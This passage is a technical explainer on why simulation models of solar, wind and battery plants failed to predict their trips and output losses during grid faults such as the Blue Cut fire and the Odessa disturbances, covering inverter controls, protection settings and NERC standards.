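# Why simulation models of solar, wind and battery plants fail to predict how the plants behave

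## How inverter-based plants work and how they are simulated

Solar farms, battery plants and most modern wind farms are inverter-based resources (IBRs), which are power plants that feed the electricity grid through power electronics. Coal, gas, nuclear and hydroelectric plants have synchronous generators, whose heavy rotors turn in step with the grid's alternating current and couple to it magnetically. When a short circuit occurs on a nearby line, the physics of the rotor largely determines how a synchronous generator responds, whereas software and the settings that engineers have entered determine most of an IBR's response.

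Grid planners use simulation to predict that response. Each plant has a dynamic model, the set of equations and settings that represents its response over milliseconds to seconds. Planners combine the models of a whole region, apply a simulated short circuit, and check whether voltage and frequency recover. The results help them decide whether a new plant may connect and how much power the lines can safely carry. This assumes that plants behave as their models do. Since 2016 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's grid, has investigated a series of disturbances in which many solar and wind plants did not behave as modelled. In *Why Aren’t We Predicting Large-Scale Disturbances?*, the NERC engineer Alex Shattuck called the mismatch between models and plants a main theme of those investigations.

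### From the panel to the grid

The panels in a solar farm produce direct current (dc), which flows onto a dc bus, a pair of conductors with capacitors across them that store a small amount of energy at a nearly constant voltage. The inverter draws power from the bus. Its transistors switch on and off thousands of times a second, and a filter smooths the pulses into alternating current (ac) at the grid's frequency. A battery plant has the same layout, except that power can flow both ways. Type 3 and type 4 wind turbines also count as IBRs. In a type 4 turbine, all of the power passes through a converter from ac to dc and back to ac. In a type 3 turbine, the converter feeds only the rotor, and the rest of the generator connects directly to the grid.

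NERC's *An Introduction to Inverter-Based Resources on the Bulk Power System* (2023) describes the remaining equipment, which collects the power. Transformers near the inverters raise the voltage. Feeders, together called the collector system, carry the output of the whole site to a substation, where a larger transformer raises the voltage again. A tie-line then runs to the point of interconnection, where the plant owner's equipment meets the transmission company's. A large plant can have hundreds of inverters, and each one measures the voltage at its own terminals, which differs from the voltage at the point of interconnection. The same disturbance can therefore shut down some inverters while others nearby keep running.

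A plant controller measures conditions at the substation and sends targets to the inverters at most about ten times a second, while each inverter runs its own, much faster controls. When the voltage falls below about 0.9 per unit (pu), or 90% of nominal, the plant controller normally freezes its commands, and the inverters rely on their own controls until the voltage recovers. NERC's voluntary guideline *BPS-Connected Inverter-Based Resource Performance* (2018) describes how this handover went wrong in southern California in October 2017, during the disturbance caused by the Canyon 2 fire. The plant controllers resumed command before the inverters had fully recovered and applied the slow ramp limits meant for ordinary operation, which held back the output of several large plants.

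*High-Level Overview of Inverter-Based Resources (IBRs)* (Andy Hoke, 2023) describes an inverter's controls as a set of nested loops. One loop regulates the current through the filter, and slower loops around it regulate power. All of them depend on the phase-locked loop (PLL), which estimates the angle and frequency of the grid voltage. Conventional inverters are "grid-following", meaning they rely on an existing healthy voltage waveform and inject current in step with it. Without a good estimate of the angle, they cannot control their current properly.

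The usual PLL works as follows. Let $V$ be the size of the grid voltage, $\theta_g$ its true angle and $\theta$ the inverter's estimate. The software converts the three measured phase voltages into two numbers:

$v_d = V\cos(\theta_g - \theta)$ and $v_q = V\sin(\theta_g - \theta)$

If the estimate is right, $v_q$ is zero. If it is wrong, a controller adjusts the estimated frequency in proportion to $v_q$ and to its accumulated sum over time:

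$\omega = \omega_0 + K_p v_q + K_i \int v_q\,dt$

Here $\omega_0$ is the nominal frequency, and $K_p$ and $K_i$ are tuning constants. Integrating $\omega$ over time gives the new angle estimate, so the loop can correct the angle only by changing its frequency estimate. When the grid's angle jumps, the frequency estimate spikes, even if the grid is still running at exactly 60 Hz.

NERC's 2018 guideline illustrates this with a simulated PLL. The voltage dips to 0.5 pu for about six cycles, and its angle jumps by 60 degrees at the start of the dip and by 170 degrees at the end. The PLL catches up with the new angle within a couple of cycles, which is good performance, but its frequency output swings widely in the meantime. To move its angle estimate back by 60 degrees in two cycles, a PLL on a 60 Hz grid must run an average of 5 Hz slow. This is harmless inside the control loop but a serious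 problem if a protective function treats the PLL's output as the grid frequency, as happened during the Blue Cut fire of 2016.

Current limits also affect the response. According to Hoke, a synchronous generator supplies four to seven times its rated current to a short circuit. An inverter's transistors would fail at that level, so its software caps the current at little more than the rated value. Power is voltage times current, so an inverter capped at its rated current can deliver at most half its rated power at a voltage of 0.5 pu. Other settings divide the capped current between active power, which does useful work, and reactive power, which helps hold up the voltage.

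Protective functions run alongside the controls. Each one compares a measurement with a threshold and shuts equipment down if the measurement stays beyond it for a set time. NERC lists more than a dozen for the inverter alone, including excess current, abnormal voltage or frequency, loss of synchronism, current flowing backwards into the panels, and high temperature. Relays in the feeders and the substation have their own. Some of these functions were carried over from small inverters on local distribution networks. Anti-islanding protection shuts an inverter down when the local network loses its connection to the main grid, so that the inverter does not keep a line live while crews repair it. One version, phase-jump protection, trips on a sudden change of voltage angle. A distant short circuit on the transmission system can cause the same change, and NERC's guideline advises owners of transmission-connected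 plants to disable anti-islanding functions.

### Faults, ride-through and tripping

A fault is a short circuit. Lightning, a fallen tree or wildfire smoke lets current pass from one conductor to another or to the ground. The voltage collapses at that spot and sags across the surrounding region until relays detect the fault and open the circuit breakers at the ends of the line. In a normally cleared fault, this protection works as designed and takes a few cycles of the ac waveform. The fault that began the Blue Cut disturbance cleared in under three cycles, which is less than 50 milliseconds on a 60 Hz grid. Power then takes other routes, and voltage angles across the region shift. A nearby plant is exposed to the voltage dip, the angle shift and perhaps a brief overvoltage, all within about a tenth of a second. Faults like this are routine, and planners design the grid so that losing the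 faulted line does not bring down anything else.

Operators want plants to ride through disturbances, which means to stay connected and keep supplying current. The definition in *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025) requires that a plant "remains connected and continues to operate through voltage or frequency system disturbances". It was issued by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US regulator that approves NERC's standards. The standards set a boundary based on how far voltage or frequency departs from normal and for how long, and plants must ride through everything inside it. NERC had to stress that plants don't have to trip outside the boundary, because many owners had copied it into their inverters as the trip setting when the equipment could have tolerated more.

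In a trip, a protective function disconnects the inverter. The transistors stop switching within microseconds, and a breaker may open afterwards. The inverter takes one or two minutes to restart if it needs a full reset, and five minutes in many plants whose software contains a timer taken from the rules for distribution networks. After some trips, the inverter stays off until someone resets it by hand.

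Momentary cessation is a response between riding through a disturbance and tripping. The inverter stops injecting current while the voltage is outside a set band, roughly 0.9 to 1.1 pu in many plants, but stays connected and resumes when the voltage returns. NERC traces the practice to distribution networks, where utilities wanted small generators to stop supplying current during a disturbance. Manufacturers carried it over into inverters for large plants, although most of that hardware did not require it at such shallow voltage dips. Its three settings are the voltage threshold, the delay before recovery starts, and the rate at which current recovers. NERC recommends a delay of one to three cycles and a recovery rate of at least 100% of output per second. At that rate a plant returns to full output in about a second, compared with ten seconds at 10% per second. A grid operator who has lost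 a thousand megawatts needs to know whether they will return in one second, ten seconds or five minutes, and a model can predict this only if these settings are correct.

### Phasor and electromagnetic transient simulation

Planners mostly use phasor simulation, which describes each voltage and current by a magnitude and an angle and assumes that these change slowly compared with the 60 Hz wave. For a line with inductance $L$, this replaces the exact differential equation, $v = L\,di/dt$, with a multiplication, $V = j\omega L I$, where $j$ marks a quarter-cycle shift in angle. The program can then take time steps of several milliseconds and simulate a grid with thousands of generators. However, according to Hoke, phasor programs can miss anything faster than a few hertz.

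Most phasor studies also keep only the balanced part of the three phase voltages (the positive sequence) and ignore the unbalanced parts. If a fault takes one phase to zero and leaves the other two at 1.0 pu, the positive-sequence voltage is the average of the three, about 0.67 pu, but a protective function that monitors each phase separately would measure zero on the faulted phase. NERC's 2018 guideline warns that many protective functions work phase by phase, so a positive-sequence study may show a plant riding through a fault that would trip it. Engineers then have to use their judgement and disconnect the plant in the simulation themselves. Phasors also cannot represent very short voltage spikes, because they describe a wave by a single magnitude and angle. During the Canyon 2 fire disturbance, inverters tripped on spikes that lasted less than a quarter of a cycle.

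Electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulation solves the differential equations directly. It computes the instantaneous voltage and current on each phase, typically in steps of tens of microseconds, so it can represent the PLL, the current control and fast protection as they operate on the actual waveform. Hoke notes that it runs orders of magnitude slower, and that even his own studies leave out the switching of individual transistors, which is too fast to affect grid stability much. PJM, which operates the grid in much of the eastern United States, holds that only EMT simulation can accurately capture ride-through and fast control responses. Planners are still learning to use it at scale. Texas RE's *Electromagnetic Transient Modeling Update* reports that a NERC committee did not approve a NERC task force's first two white papers on adopting EMT studies until June 2025.

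But a more detailed method does not guarantee a correct model. Shattuck reports that in the 2022 disturbance near Odessa, Texas, which involved about 1,700 MW of inverter-based plants, no phasor or EMT model reproduced its plant's ride-through behaviour.

### Who writes the models and who uses them

Both kinds of simulation need a model of each plant, and engineers can use several types. A standard library model is generic, publicly documented and included with the simulation software. Its equations are fixed, and the user fits it to a plant by choosing parameters. The set commonly used for phasor studies has separate blocks for the inverter, its electrical controls and the plant controller. A manufacturer-specific model, also called user-defined, is one that the equipment maker or a consultant writes for a particular product, often as a closed file that others can run but not read. A real-code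 model is one that the manufacturer compiles from the control code that runs in the actual inverter.

The manufacturer knows the software best but does not usually decide how a given plant uses it. The generator owner buys the equipment, and contractors build the plant and enter the settings. The values they leave in the equipment, called the as-left settings, may differ from those in the design documents or in a model that the owner submitted months or years earlier. The model goes to the transmission planner, who studies whether the grid will withstand faults in coming years, and to the system operator, who runs the grid hour by hour. Neither normally has access to the inverters. Shattuck argues that better models must start with a reliable record of the settings on site. He does not put most of the blame on planners, who work with the inputs they receive.

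In the United States, FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) requires generator owners to give their transmission planner a positive-sequence model with its parameters and documentation. Owners of IBRs on NERC's register must also supply an EMT model, except for older plants whose manufacturer no longer supports one. For planning studies of whole regions, owners may submit standard library models, user-defined models or both.

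In 2006, FERC certified NERC to develop and enforce reliability standards under the Federal Power Act. The standards become mandatory once FERC approves them, while NERC's guidelines are voluntary. FERC can also direct NERC to write standards on a given subject, as it did for IBRs in 2023. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) is the system operator for most of Texas, including the area around Odessa. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs Australia's main power systems and checks the models of plants applying to connect to them.

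### Verification, validation and three kinds of error

Engineers use "verification" and "validation" in several senses, so NERC proposed fixed definitions, which FERC approved in February 2026. Model verification means reviewing documents on the equipment's design and settings to confirm that the model's structure and parameter values represent the equipment. Model validation means judging how closely the model's simulated output matches recorded measurements. A model can pass verification and still be wrong if the documents do not match the settings left on the equipment. Validation can expose such an error, but only if the measurements include an event severe enough for the wrong setting to affect the plant's response. If a plant has operated for years without a nearby fault, its measurements provide little evidence of how it would ride through one.

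Investigators have found three broad kinds of error in models. A parameter error is a wrong number in a correct equation, such as a momentary cessation threshold of 0.7 pu for an inverter that uses 0.9 pu. A structural simplification omits or averages part of the physics or control. For example, a positive-sequence model does not represent each phase separately. Missing logic is a discrete function of the equipment, such as a trip or a change of control mode, that the model omits.

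## The Blue Cut fire of 2016 and the first evidence of a gap

On the morning of 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire started in the Cajon Pass, northeast of Los Angeles. It soon reached a corridor with three 500 kV lines belonging to the utility Southern California Edison (SCE) and two 287 kV lines belonging to the city of Los Angeles. According to NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017), the fire caused fifteen faults on these lines by the end of the day. The faults were similar in size and duration, and protection cleared all of them normally. After four of them, solar output in the region suddenly dropped.

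The largest drop came at 11:45, when two phases of a 500 kV line shorted together. Breakers cleared the fault in 2.5 cycles, or about 42 milliseconds, and solar output fell by 1,178 MW. The plants' own controls had reduced the output; the fault had not cut any of the plants off from the grid. The real drop may have been larger, since SCE's system took a reading only about every four seconds. Frequency across the Western Interconnection, the shared grid of western North America, fell to 59.867 Hz and took about seven minutes to recover. Three more faults that afternoon, each between one phase and the ground, reduced solar output by 234, 311 and 30 MW.

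The grid stayed stable because other generators had spare capacity. But SCE and the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, found that solar plants responded the same way to further faults over the following months. By May 2017 they had listed eleven such events, including the four on the day of the fire.

A task force from NERC and the Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), the regional reliability body for the western grid, investigated with the help of inverter manufacturers. Its data covered 26 large solar sites with inverters from ten manufacturers, according to NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018). The task force attributed about 700 MW of the 11:45 loss to trips on a false frequency reading, about 450 MW to momentary cessation, and about 100 MW to trips on excess dc current. These figures are rounded and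 add up to slightly more than the measured total.

### How a steady grid produced a reading of 57 Hz

The inverters behind the 700 MW were set to trip at a frequency of 57 Hz or below. The western grid's frequency never came near that value, but these inverters got their frequency reading from the PLL, whose estimate swings when the voltage angle jumps.

When two phases short together, their voltages pull toward each other, so the angle of each shifts abruptly. The angles shift again when the breakers open. Frequency is the rate at which the angle advances: at 60 Hz, it advances 360 degrees in each cycle of 1/60 of a second. If the angle also jumps by $\Delta\theta$ degrees during a measuring window of $T$ seconds, the frequency measured over that window is

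$f = 60 + \dfrac{\Delta\theta}{360\,T}$

NERC's report does not give the size of the phase jump at the plants, but a backward jump of 18 degrees, a twentieth of a cycle, can serve as an illustration. If frequency is measured over the length of one normal cycle, the voltage completes only 0.95 of a cycle in that time, so the measured frequency is 0.95 × 60 = 57 Hz. A forward jump of the same size would give 63 Hz. In both cases, the generators on the grid are still turning at almost exactly their normal speed.

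The calculated frequency depends on the measurement window as much as on the size of the phase jump. The same 18-degree jump gives a reading of 59.5 Hz over six cycles and 59.95 Hz over a full second. The affected inverters used a nearly instantaneous reading and a trip time of 10 milliseconds, which is less than one cycle, so a waveform disturbance that lasted no longer than the fault could shut them down. They then waited about five minutes before restarting.

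The 57 Hz setting came from a NERC reliability standard, PRC-024-2, which had taken effect eleven weeks before the fire. It lists how long a plant must stay connected at each abnormal frequency. For the western grid, the table gives 0.75 seconds at 57.3 Hz and "instantaneous trip" at 57 Hz and below. NERC meant that a plant was allowed to trip at that point, but the manufacturer and the solar developer thought it was required to.

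Manufacturers tested this explanation by feeding their inverters the voltage waveforms that fault recorders at transmission substations had captured. In one inverter model, the PLL's frequency reading was very close to the 57 Hz trip setting. NERC found that the problem was confined to a single manufacturer, which agreed to add a delay. Its inverters would trip only after five seconds of low frequency or two seconds of high frequency, and would restart after 150 seconds instead of five minutes. A phase jump disturbs the frequency reading for only a cycle or two, which is too short to trip an inverter with this delay, whereas a real shortage of generation keeps the frequency low for much longer.

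### Momentary cessation and the slow return

Most of the inverters installed at the time used momentary cessation when the voltage was outside 0.9 to 1.1 pu. A fault on a 500 kV line pulls the voltage below 0.9 pu over a wide area. Solar plants in southern California cluster on sunny land near transmission lines, so one fault could affect many of them at once. The 100 MW that tripped on dc overcurrent had also gone into momentary cessation first. Manufacturers had not found the cause of those trips when NERC published its report.

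The owners of these plants had reason to think nothing had gone wrong. PRC-024-2 forbade tripping inside its boundary, but manufacturers did not count momentary cessation as a trip, and some called it ride-through. CAISO's standard contract for connecting such plants allowed them to "cease to inject current into the transmission grid during a fault". The behaviour was also not always easy to change. At least one manufacturer told the task force that 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement before they could keep supplying current when voltage fell below 0.9 pu.

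By default, these inverters waited between 50 milliseconds and one second after the voltage recovered, then ramped back up. Owners told NERC that the ramp usually took two to five seconds. On 16 August, the inverters in momentary cessation took about two minutes to return to their earlier output. In *Momentary Cessation* (2020), a report for Sandia National Laboratories, Guttromson and Behnke attribute delays of up to two minutes in the California events to rate limits in the plant controllers. About two thirds of the lost generation returned within five minutes. Three plants, totalling 400 MW, did not return until the next day, reportedly because the grid operator had ordered them to curtail output.

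### What the planning models predicted

According to planners' dynamic models for the western grid, large solar plants should have lost no output in these disturbances. A study with these models would have shown voltage dipping during a fault and recovering quickly. Guttromson and Behnke, who worked with NERC on its advice to plant owners, call the resulting planning assessments "overly optimistic".

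They trace part of the error to the standard library models. A WECC task force led the development of the current generation of these models between 2009 and 2014. The task force did not explicitly provide for momentary cessation because, they say, few North American inverters used it at the time. This is hard to reconcile with NERC's 2016 finding that most installed inverters used it and that some were too old to change cheaply. Modellers may not have known what manufacturers had already put into their products.

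Engineers could still approximate the behaviour with the library models. One block contains a table of up to four voltages, each with a maximum current, and an engineer can set the maximum to zero below a chosen voltage. In Guttromson and Behnke's example, the limit on active current falls from 1.15 pu to zero when the voltage drops below 0.75 pu. A NERC notice, *Recommended Practices for Modeling Momentary Cessation* (2018), gave owners instructions for this. However, the model accepts only one voltage threshold, while in some inverters the threshold depends on how long the dip lasts. The model can delay the return of active current but not of reactive current. A switch in a different block also overrides the table unless it is off.

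The simulation models could not have reproduced the false frequency trip with any parameter values. When the task force simulated the effects of momentary cessation after the fire, it left out frequency errors because the software could not represent them, and assumed that the manufacturer's change of settings would solve the problem.

For those simulations, WECC and SCE replaced every solar plant model in the study area with one generic model and gave all the plants the same settings, as a deliberate worst case. WECC started from a snapshot of the grid on 2 March 2017, when solar output in CAISO's area reached a record 9,066 MW, and simulated a four-cycle fault at a 500 kV substation. The results depended heavily on the voltage threshold below which inverters stopped injecting current. With the threshold at 0.9 pu, 7,198 MW of solar generation stopped injecting current, compared with 5,421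 MW at 0.75 pu. In SCE's parallel study, a threshold of 0.5 pu affected very few inverters.

Even with the larger loss, if power recovered at 10% of output per second, the frequency stayed above the level at which relays automatically disconnect customers. If all 7,198 MW tripped instead, the frequency fell to about 59.37 Hz, below that level. SCE simulated tripping with a different snapshot of the grid, in which 5,563 MW was lost and the frequency fell to a minimum of 59.62 Hz. Based on these studies, the task force recommended that inverters return to full output within five seconds.

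The 7,200 MW is an upper bound on the solar output one fault could interrupt, as the task force said. When the task force simulated the actual 11:45 fault with every inverter set to stop at 0.9 pu, about 4,013 MW entered momentary cessation, compared with roughly 450 MW in the records. The uniform setting and the study's high solar output probably explain much of the difference. SCE's readings also missed any inverter that stopped and recovered between two samples.

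However, the simulations were too optimistic about how quickly power would recover. The task force considered recovery at 10% per second, or ten seconds in all, a conservative assumption, and thought installed equipment took closer to one second. The recovery it had just recorded took about two minutes. The generic model left out the slow ramp that plant controllers impose, so the only simulated case slower than ten seconds was the one in which the power did not come back at all.

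### The Canyon 2 fire as a test of the repair

On 20 June 2017, NERC issued a Level 2 alert, which obliges recipients to reply but only recommends action. The alert recommended that owners make sure their inverters would not trip on false frequency readings and that any inverter using momentary cessation return to full output within five seconds. By the 31 August deadline, the replies showed that more than 6,200 MW of solar capacity, 37% of the total reported, was susceptible to the false frequency trip. Owners had by then corrected 68% of it. By 9 October, the manufacturer had updated over 97% of its transmission-connected solar inverters in CAISO's area.

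On that day, the Canyon 2 fire caused two faults east of Los Angeles, just over two minutes apart. Both were short circuits between two phases, like the worst fault at Blue Cut, and both cleared in under three cycles. NERC and WECC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018) found that no inverter tripped on frequency, so the added delay seems to have worked. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the faults were on different lines than in 2016. But some inverters from one manufacturer logged a loss of PLL synchronism, which suggests that the faults did disturb voltage angles at the plants.

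Solar output nevertheless fell by 682 MW after the first fault and 937 MW after the second. Six plants accounted for most of the reduction. Momentary cessation was still common, and plant controllers again slowed the recovery, but overvoltage protection caused most of the trips. Some manufacturers' software sampled the voltage thousands of times a second and compared the unfiltered samples with a limit meant for an average over the whole wave. In one recording, the voltage was above 1.2 pu for about 1.3 milliseconds. Surge arresters protect equipment from spikes that short. The trip opened a circuit breaker, which takes two or three cycles to operate and so was too slow to help.

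The spikes could also trip an inverter through its dc side. When the ac voltage briefly exceeds the dc voltage, current can flow backwards through the diodes beside the inverter's transistors toward the panels. One manufacturer treated this as a major fault that someone had to reset by hand, and its inverters stayed off for 81 minutes on average. According to several manufacturers, the reverse current does not damage the inverters, and panels can withstand at least their rated current in reverse. Inverters that tripped because the PLL had lost synchronism restarted after five minutes.

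The investigators could not fully explain the spikes. Voltages at the inverters were much higher than at the point where each plant meets the grid. NERC and WECC suspected the capacitor banks that many solar plants use to support voltage on their own feeders. If the inverters have stopped injecting current when the fault clears, the capacitors may push the plant's voltage too high for a fraction of a cycle before the inverters resume. In that case, this pause in current, called momentary cessation, helped to cause the trips that followed it. The report recommended electromagnetic transient (EMT) studies to find out.

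Like the 57 Hz trips of the year before, the overvoltage trips involved settings derived from PRC-024-2. Every owner who answered the investigators' request had based the inverters' voltage protection on the boundary in that standard, and some still believed that inverters had to trip outside it. NERC had corrected the same misreading of the frequency table in its Blue Cut report four months earlier. The repair had changed one setting in one manufacturer's products, and the settings that others had derived from the standard remained in place.

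### The 2018 alert

By early 2018, NERC no longer supported its five-second allowance. The task force had based it on how fast frequency falls after a loss of generation, but further simulations showed that the grid could become unstable over a wide area when recovery was delayed by more than half a second. NERC now wanted owners to eliminate momentary cessation wherever the equipment allowed, and to shorten it as far as possible elsewhere. NERC's *Resource Loss Protection Criteria Assessment* (2018) also examined whether momentary cessation should change how large a sudden loss of generation the western grid must be able to withstand. At the time, the criterion was the loss of two units at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona.

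On 1 May 2018, NERC issued another Level 2 alert, which covered models as well as settings. It gave owners of solar plants of 75 MVA or more until 31 July to send planners models that matched how their plants actually operated, especially their momentary cessation and recovery. If different settings could improve the equipment's performance, owners were also to send a model with those settings. The alert also recommended that owners remove ramp limits after faults, widen voltage trip settings and make the detection of reverse dc current less sensitive. Planners and operators had until 7 December to repeat their stability studies with the new models.

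According to *Model Verification for Inverter-Based Resources for Improved Bulk Power System Reliability*, the replies showed that most of the solar plants used momentary cessation with a threshold of around 0.86 to 0.9 pu. Only about half could return to their earlier output in less than a second. NERC relied on the owners to enter such values correctly in the models, and in 2024 it was still comparing models with installed settings.

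The alert came eleven days after another fault, according to NERC's *April May 2018 Solar PV Disturbance Report*. That fault had cut solar output by 877 MW, and one on 11 May cut it by 711 MW. Momentary cessation and tight undervoltage settings were again among the main causes. In January 2020, more than a year after the deadline, Guttromson and Behnke reported that the planners' studies were still under way.

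## The Odessa faults of 2021 and 2022 and the return of known causes

Up to 2020, all the solar disturbances NERC had reviewed were in southern California. Texas has its own grid, and its first widespread loss of solar power came on 9 May 2021. At 11:21 a.m., a gas turbine near Odessa was starting up for a test when a surge arrester failed and shorted one phase of the turbine's transformer to ground. Breakers cleared the fault within three cycles. According to *Odessa Disturbance* (2021), a joint report by NERC and Texas RE, the regional reliability body for Texas, the gas plant lost 192 MW, wind farms lost 36 MW and solar plants lost 1,112 MW. Some of the affected solar plants were 200 miles away. Frequency fell to about 59.8 Hz.

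On 4 June 2022, another arrester failed near Odessa, this time on the 345 kV network, and breakers again cleared the fault in about three cycles. NERC and Texas RE reported losses of 1,711 MW of solar and 844 MW of synchronous generation. ERCOT's *Odessa Disturbance 2 Update* (2022), a presentation from two months after the fault, puts them at 1,709 MW and 851 MW. Frequency fell to 59.7 Hz and took 80 seconds to recover. ERCOT called on 1,227 MW of reserve power and 1,116 MW from large customers paid to let the operator cut their supply.

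The two faults can be compared unusually well because they happened in the same area around the middle of the day, and the lowest voltage on the 345 kV network was 0.72 pu in the first and 0.71 pu in the second. Owners had thirteen months between the two faults to make repairs. But Texas had more solar plants by 2022, and the synchronous plants lost far more power in the second event.

The official figures also leave out much of the output that solar plants lost while the voltage was low. At 22 plants with fast recorders, output in June 2022 fell by a combined 3,330 MW. Many of these plants recovered quickly, so ERCOT left them out of the 1,709 MW. ERCOT found that many inverters gave priority to reactive current during the dip and cut their active current to zero, although some could have reduced it in proportion to the voltage. Its engineers asked why this response was so common.

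### What tripped the plants in 2021

The largest cause in 2021 was loss of PLL synchronism, which shut down two plants with a combined output of 389 MW, including the affected plant farthest from the fault. The inverters at both plants tripped when the voltage angle shifted suddenly by about ten degrees, then waited five minutes before restarting. NERC's 2018 guideline had advised against this trip because a PLL recovers quickly. The manufacturer agreed that other protective functions were enough and was shipping new inverters with this trip disabled, but it changed existing inverters only if their owners asked.

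Overvoltage protection inside the inverters accounted for another 269 MW. The manufacturer had fixed the threshold at 1.3 pu in the software, and plant staff could not change it. Like the limits that tripped plants during the Canyon 2 fire, it applied to the instantaneous peak voltage.

A recording from inside an inverter at one plant helps explain why voltages at the inverters rise so far above those at the point of interconnection, a question left open after the Canyon 2 fire. The inverters had injected reactive current during the dip to support the voltage. They kept injecting it briefly after the fault cleared, when the grid voltage was already back to normal, and this pushed the voltage at their terminals above 1.3 pu. The capacitors in the inverters' output filters may have contributed. At another plant, the filter capacitors stayed connected after the inverters tripped and raised the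 plant's reactive output from 9 to 16 megavars. ERCOT had not known that the equipment did this.

A similar plant-level problem caused a loss of 147 MW. After the fault, the inverters paused for 100 milliseconds and then followed the last command they had received from the plant controller, which was to supply reactive power. This raised the voltage, which was already high. Relays on every feeder then tripped at 1.2 pu, the boundary in NERC's PRC-024 standard. The owner could not tell the investigators what equipment those relays were protecting.

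Other causes had already appeared in California. One plant lost 153 MW because its older inverters stopped injecting current when voltage fell below 0.9 pu, and its plant controller then slowed their recovery. Another lost 48 MW when its inverters tripped on low frequency, although the grid's frequency had stayed within the limits. A relay at a third plant tripped 21 MW on low frequency with no time delay, although its manufacturer recommended a delay of at least five cycles. The remaining 85 MW was lost at plants that NERC and Texas RE did not analyse or had too little data on.

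### The same plants thirteen months later

ERCOT listed each plant's losses in both events, identifying plants by letter and inverter manufacturers by number. It listed the 2022 causes separately, with the total loss and number of plants for each. The plant losses add up to these totals in only one way, so readers can match each plant to its cause. The 2021 causes in the table below come from matching ERCOT's plant losses with NERC and Texas RE's totals in the same way. Entries such as "C/D" combine two plants.

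| Plant | Manufacturer | 2021 loss (MW) and cause | 2022 loss (MW) and cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 150, PLL loss of synchronism | 133, phase jump |
| C/D | 1 | 64, inverter overvoltage | 56, phase jump |
| E | 1 | 21, feeder underfrequency | 295, inverter overvoltage |
| G/H | 1 | 239, PLL loss of synchronism | none listed |
| I/J | 1 | 205, inverter overvoltage | 196, phase jump |
| P | 1 | none listed | 259, overcurrent |
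| R | 1 | none listed | 176, overcurrent |
| K/L | 2 | 153, momentary cessation | 131, momentary cessation |
| M | 2 | 147, feeder overvoltage | 147, slow ramp after the fault |
| Q | 2 | none listed | 94, dc bus unbalance |
| S | 2 | none listed | 104, dc bus unbalance |
| T | 2 | none listed | 12, unknown |
| A | 3 | 28, unknown | none listed |
| F | 3 | 48, inverter underfrequency | 47, unknown |
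| N/O | 3 | 23, unknown | 50, overfrequency |
| U | 3 | 9, not analysed | 10, overcurrent |

The causes for 2022 are ERCOT's early findings, made while it was still holding calls with the owners. The entry for I/J is especially uncertain because the tables in NERC and Texas RE's later report are inconsistent about Plant J.

Nine entries appear in both years. Plant E added a generating unit in between, so its two figures are hard to compare. The other eight lost 799 MW in 2021 and 770 MW in 2022, so a year of warnings and repairs barely changed their total loss. The causes did change, however, and only K/L clearly failed for the same reason both times, momentary cessation.

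Some repairs had probably worked. ERCOT's list for 2022 includes neither PLL loss of synchronism, the largest cause in 2021, nor G/H, the entry with the largest loss that year. But when NERC and Texas RE asked owners after the first fault what they would change, the vast majority said they planned no changes, and several said their plant had "operated as designed". ERCOT began following up with owners individually, and Texas RE's *Inverter-Based Resources (IBR) Update* (2022), a July presentation, describes them as cooperative but often unaware of the problems until someone else raised them. Meanwhile, ERCOT had detected further solar losses of around 100 MW or more in the second half of 2021.

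Most of the losses were at plants with inverters from a few manufacturers. In 2022, plants with inverters from manufacturer 1 lost 1,116 MW, or 65% of the total, and those with inverters from manufacturer 2 lost 487 MW. Manufacturer 1 also accounted for 62% of the losses in 2021, although its inverters served only about a third of the solar capacity in Texas. All three phase-jump entries were plants with its inverters, and both trips on dc bus unbalance were at plants with inverters from manufacturer 2. Seven of the ten manufacturers with inverters in Texas do not appear in the list for either year. This suggests that design choices and default settings explain more of the losses than the severity of the faults does, although some of the other manufacturers may have had few plants in the area.

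A problem concentrated among a few manufacturers should be easier to fix, since one manufacturer's update can reach many plants. After Blue Cut, one manufacturer corrected nearly all of its inverters in California within months. In Texas, however, one of the three manufacturers, apparently number 3, had stopped making large inverters, so owners of its equipment could not expect the same help.

### One trip hides another

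Plant B lost 150 MW in 2021 because its inverters tripped on PLL loss of synchronism. In 2022 it lost 133 MW because they tripped on phase jump. Both protection functions respond to a sudden shift in voltage angle, so the inverters still tripped on the second when the first was no longer in effect.

Any machine with several protective functions running side by side can fail in this way. Suppose that function $i$ would trip the inverter at time $t_i$ after a fault begins, with $t_i$ infinite if the function would never act. The inverter then trips at

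$t_{\text{trip}} = \min(t_1, t_2, \dots, t_n)$

The event log usually shows only the function with the smallest trip time $t_i$. If an engineer disables that function, the inverter trips at the next smallest time, which may be a millisecond later. The log does not show this second trip because the inverter had already stopped before any other function could act. To check whether the repair will work, the engineer needs the trip times of all the other functions for the same waveform, either from a laboratory test of the real inverter or from a simulation that contains every function. The models of the Odessa plants lacked many of these functions.

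Trips caused by a shift in angle are especially likely to mask one another. An inverter's current depends on the difference between its voltage and the grid's, so when the grid's angle jumps, the current surges until the inverter's controls adjust. The same shift can therefore trip the PLL, phase-jump and overcurrent functions, in an order that depends on their thresholds. Overcurrent was the largest single cause in 2022, at 445 MW.

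NERC and Texas RE had seen an early sign of this in 2021. One plant tripped on PLL loss of synchronism during the 9 May fault. It was updating its inverters when another fault hit the same area on 26 June, and this time it tripped on overcurrent. The investigators questioned whether removing the PLL trip would make the plants more reliable, since other protective functions might trip them instead, as happened at Plant B a year later.

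The absence of a cause from the 2022 list in the table is weak evidence that someone had fixed it. C/D and I/J tripped on overvoltage in 2021 and on phase jump in 2022. The cause might have changed because the angle shifted more during the second fault, with the overvoltage setting left as it was. In that case the overvoltage trip was still there in 2022, but the phase-jump trip acted first.

### A repair that reduced support for the grid

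Another repair dealt with the overvoltage trips by changing how much reactive current the inverters inject during a dip. The amount depends on a setting called the K-factor. Leaving out the small band around normal voltage in which many inverters do nothing, the rule is

$I_q = K(1 - V)$

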